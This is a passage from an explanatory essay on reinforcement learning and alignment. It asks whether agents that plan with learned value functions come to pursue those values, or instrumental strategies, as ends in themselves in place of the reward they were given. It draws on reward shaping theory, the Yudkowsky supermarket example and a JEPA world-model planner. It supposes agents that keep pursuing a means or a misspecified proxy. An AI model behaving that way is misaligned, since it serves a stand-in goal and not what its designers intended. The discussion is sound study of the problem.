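A learned reward doesn't necessarily have this flaw. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on a learned reward equal to Q*(s,a) − V*(s), the same quantity that using V* as the potential gives. Maximising it exactly gives an optimal policy, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly. The guarantee for potentials doesn't cover these approximations, because their errors may not cancel along a path.

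### Do means turn into ends?

Some people in AI alignment debates argue that an agent that plans with a learned value function in effect pursues that function instead of the reward it came from. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes such a planner. It learns to represent states so that the distance between a state and the goal equals the negative of the learned value, then chooses actions to make that distance small. Supporters of this argument add that the learned values may never match the true ones, because a complex world keeps changing and some actions can't be undone.

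This is a fair account of an agent that looks one step ahead, because its stored values are its only guide to what happens after that step. The account becomes less accurate as the search deepens, because the search can then override a wrong stored value, as it did when the parcel robot's values were out of date. The values in the JEPA planner also depend on the goal, so a new goal changes what the planner pursues.

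Others make the stronger claim that strategies adopted to serve earlier values gradually become values themselves. These are hard to replace because later strategies come to depend on them, much as genes that evolved later depend on the genes for photosynthesis. On this view, an agent can't create a new goal without giving it some independent influence, just as a company can't hire people without letting them affect its culture.

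One reply is that agents can compute a policy for a small task directly from its goal, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why larger tasks would require new goals. Experiments by Sorg and colleagues partly answer this, because limited agents sometimes do better with rewards of their own. Evolution may have done something similar. Marklund and colleagues mention work that explains the desires for food and play as built-in rewards for things that only indirectly help an animal pass on its genes. In both cases, though, an outside process chose the reward because it led to better results, and the agent's own planning didn't turn a means into an end. The theorem of Ng and colleagues shows that stored worth doesn't have to become an end, but it doesn't show that evolution or training will store it in the harmless form.

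The opposite view is that an agent can revise its instrumental goals and drops them once they no longer serve their purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. Some supporters add that instrumental goals have built-in limits. A robot that goes to the storeroom only to fetch a parcel has a reason not to crush the parcel on the way.

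An agent that recomputes its values with Bellman's recurrence behaves like this, and one that keeps correcting its stored values can too. Yudkowsky thinks the human mind keeps track of means and ends in a rather ad hoc way, so people may be less consistent than the supermarket example suggests. No amount of information helps if the worth of the means has become part of the reward. The agent in the three-state example can know exactly how its world works and still stay at the means, because staying earns the most under the reward it was given.
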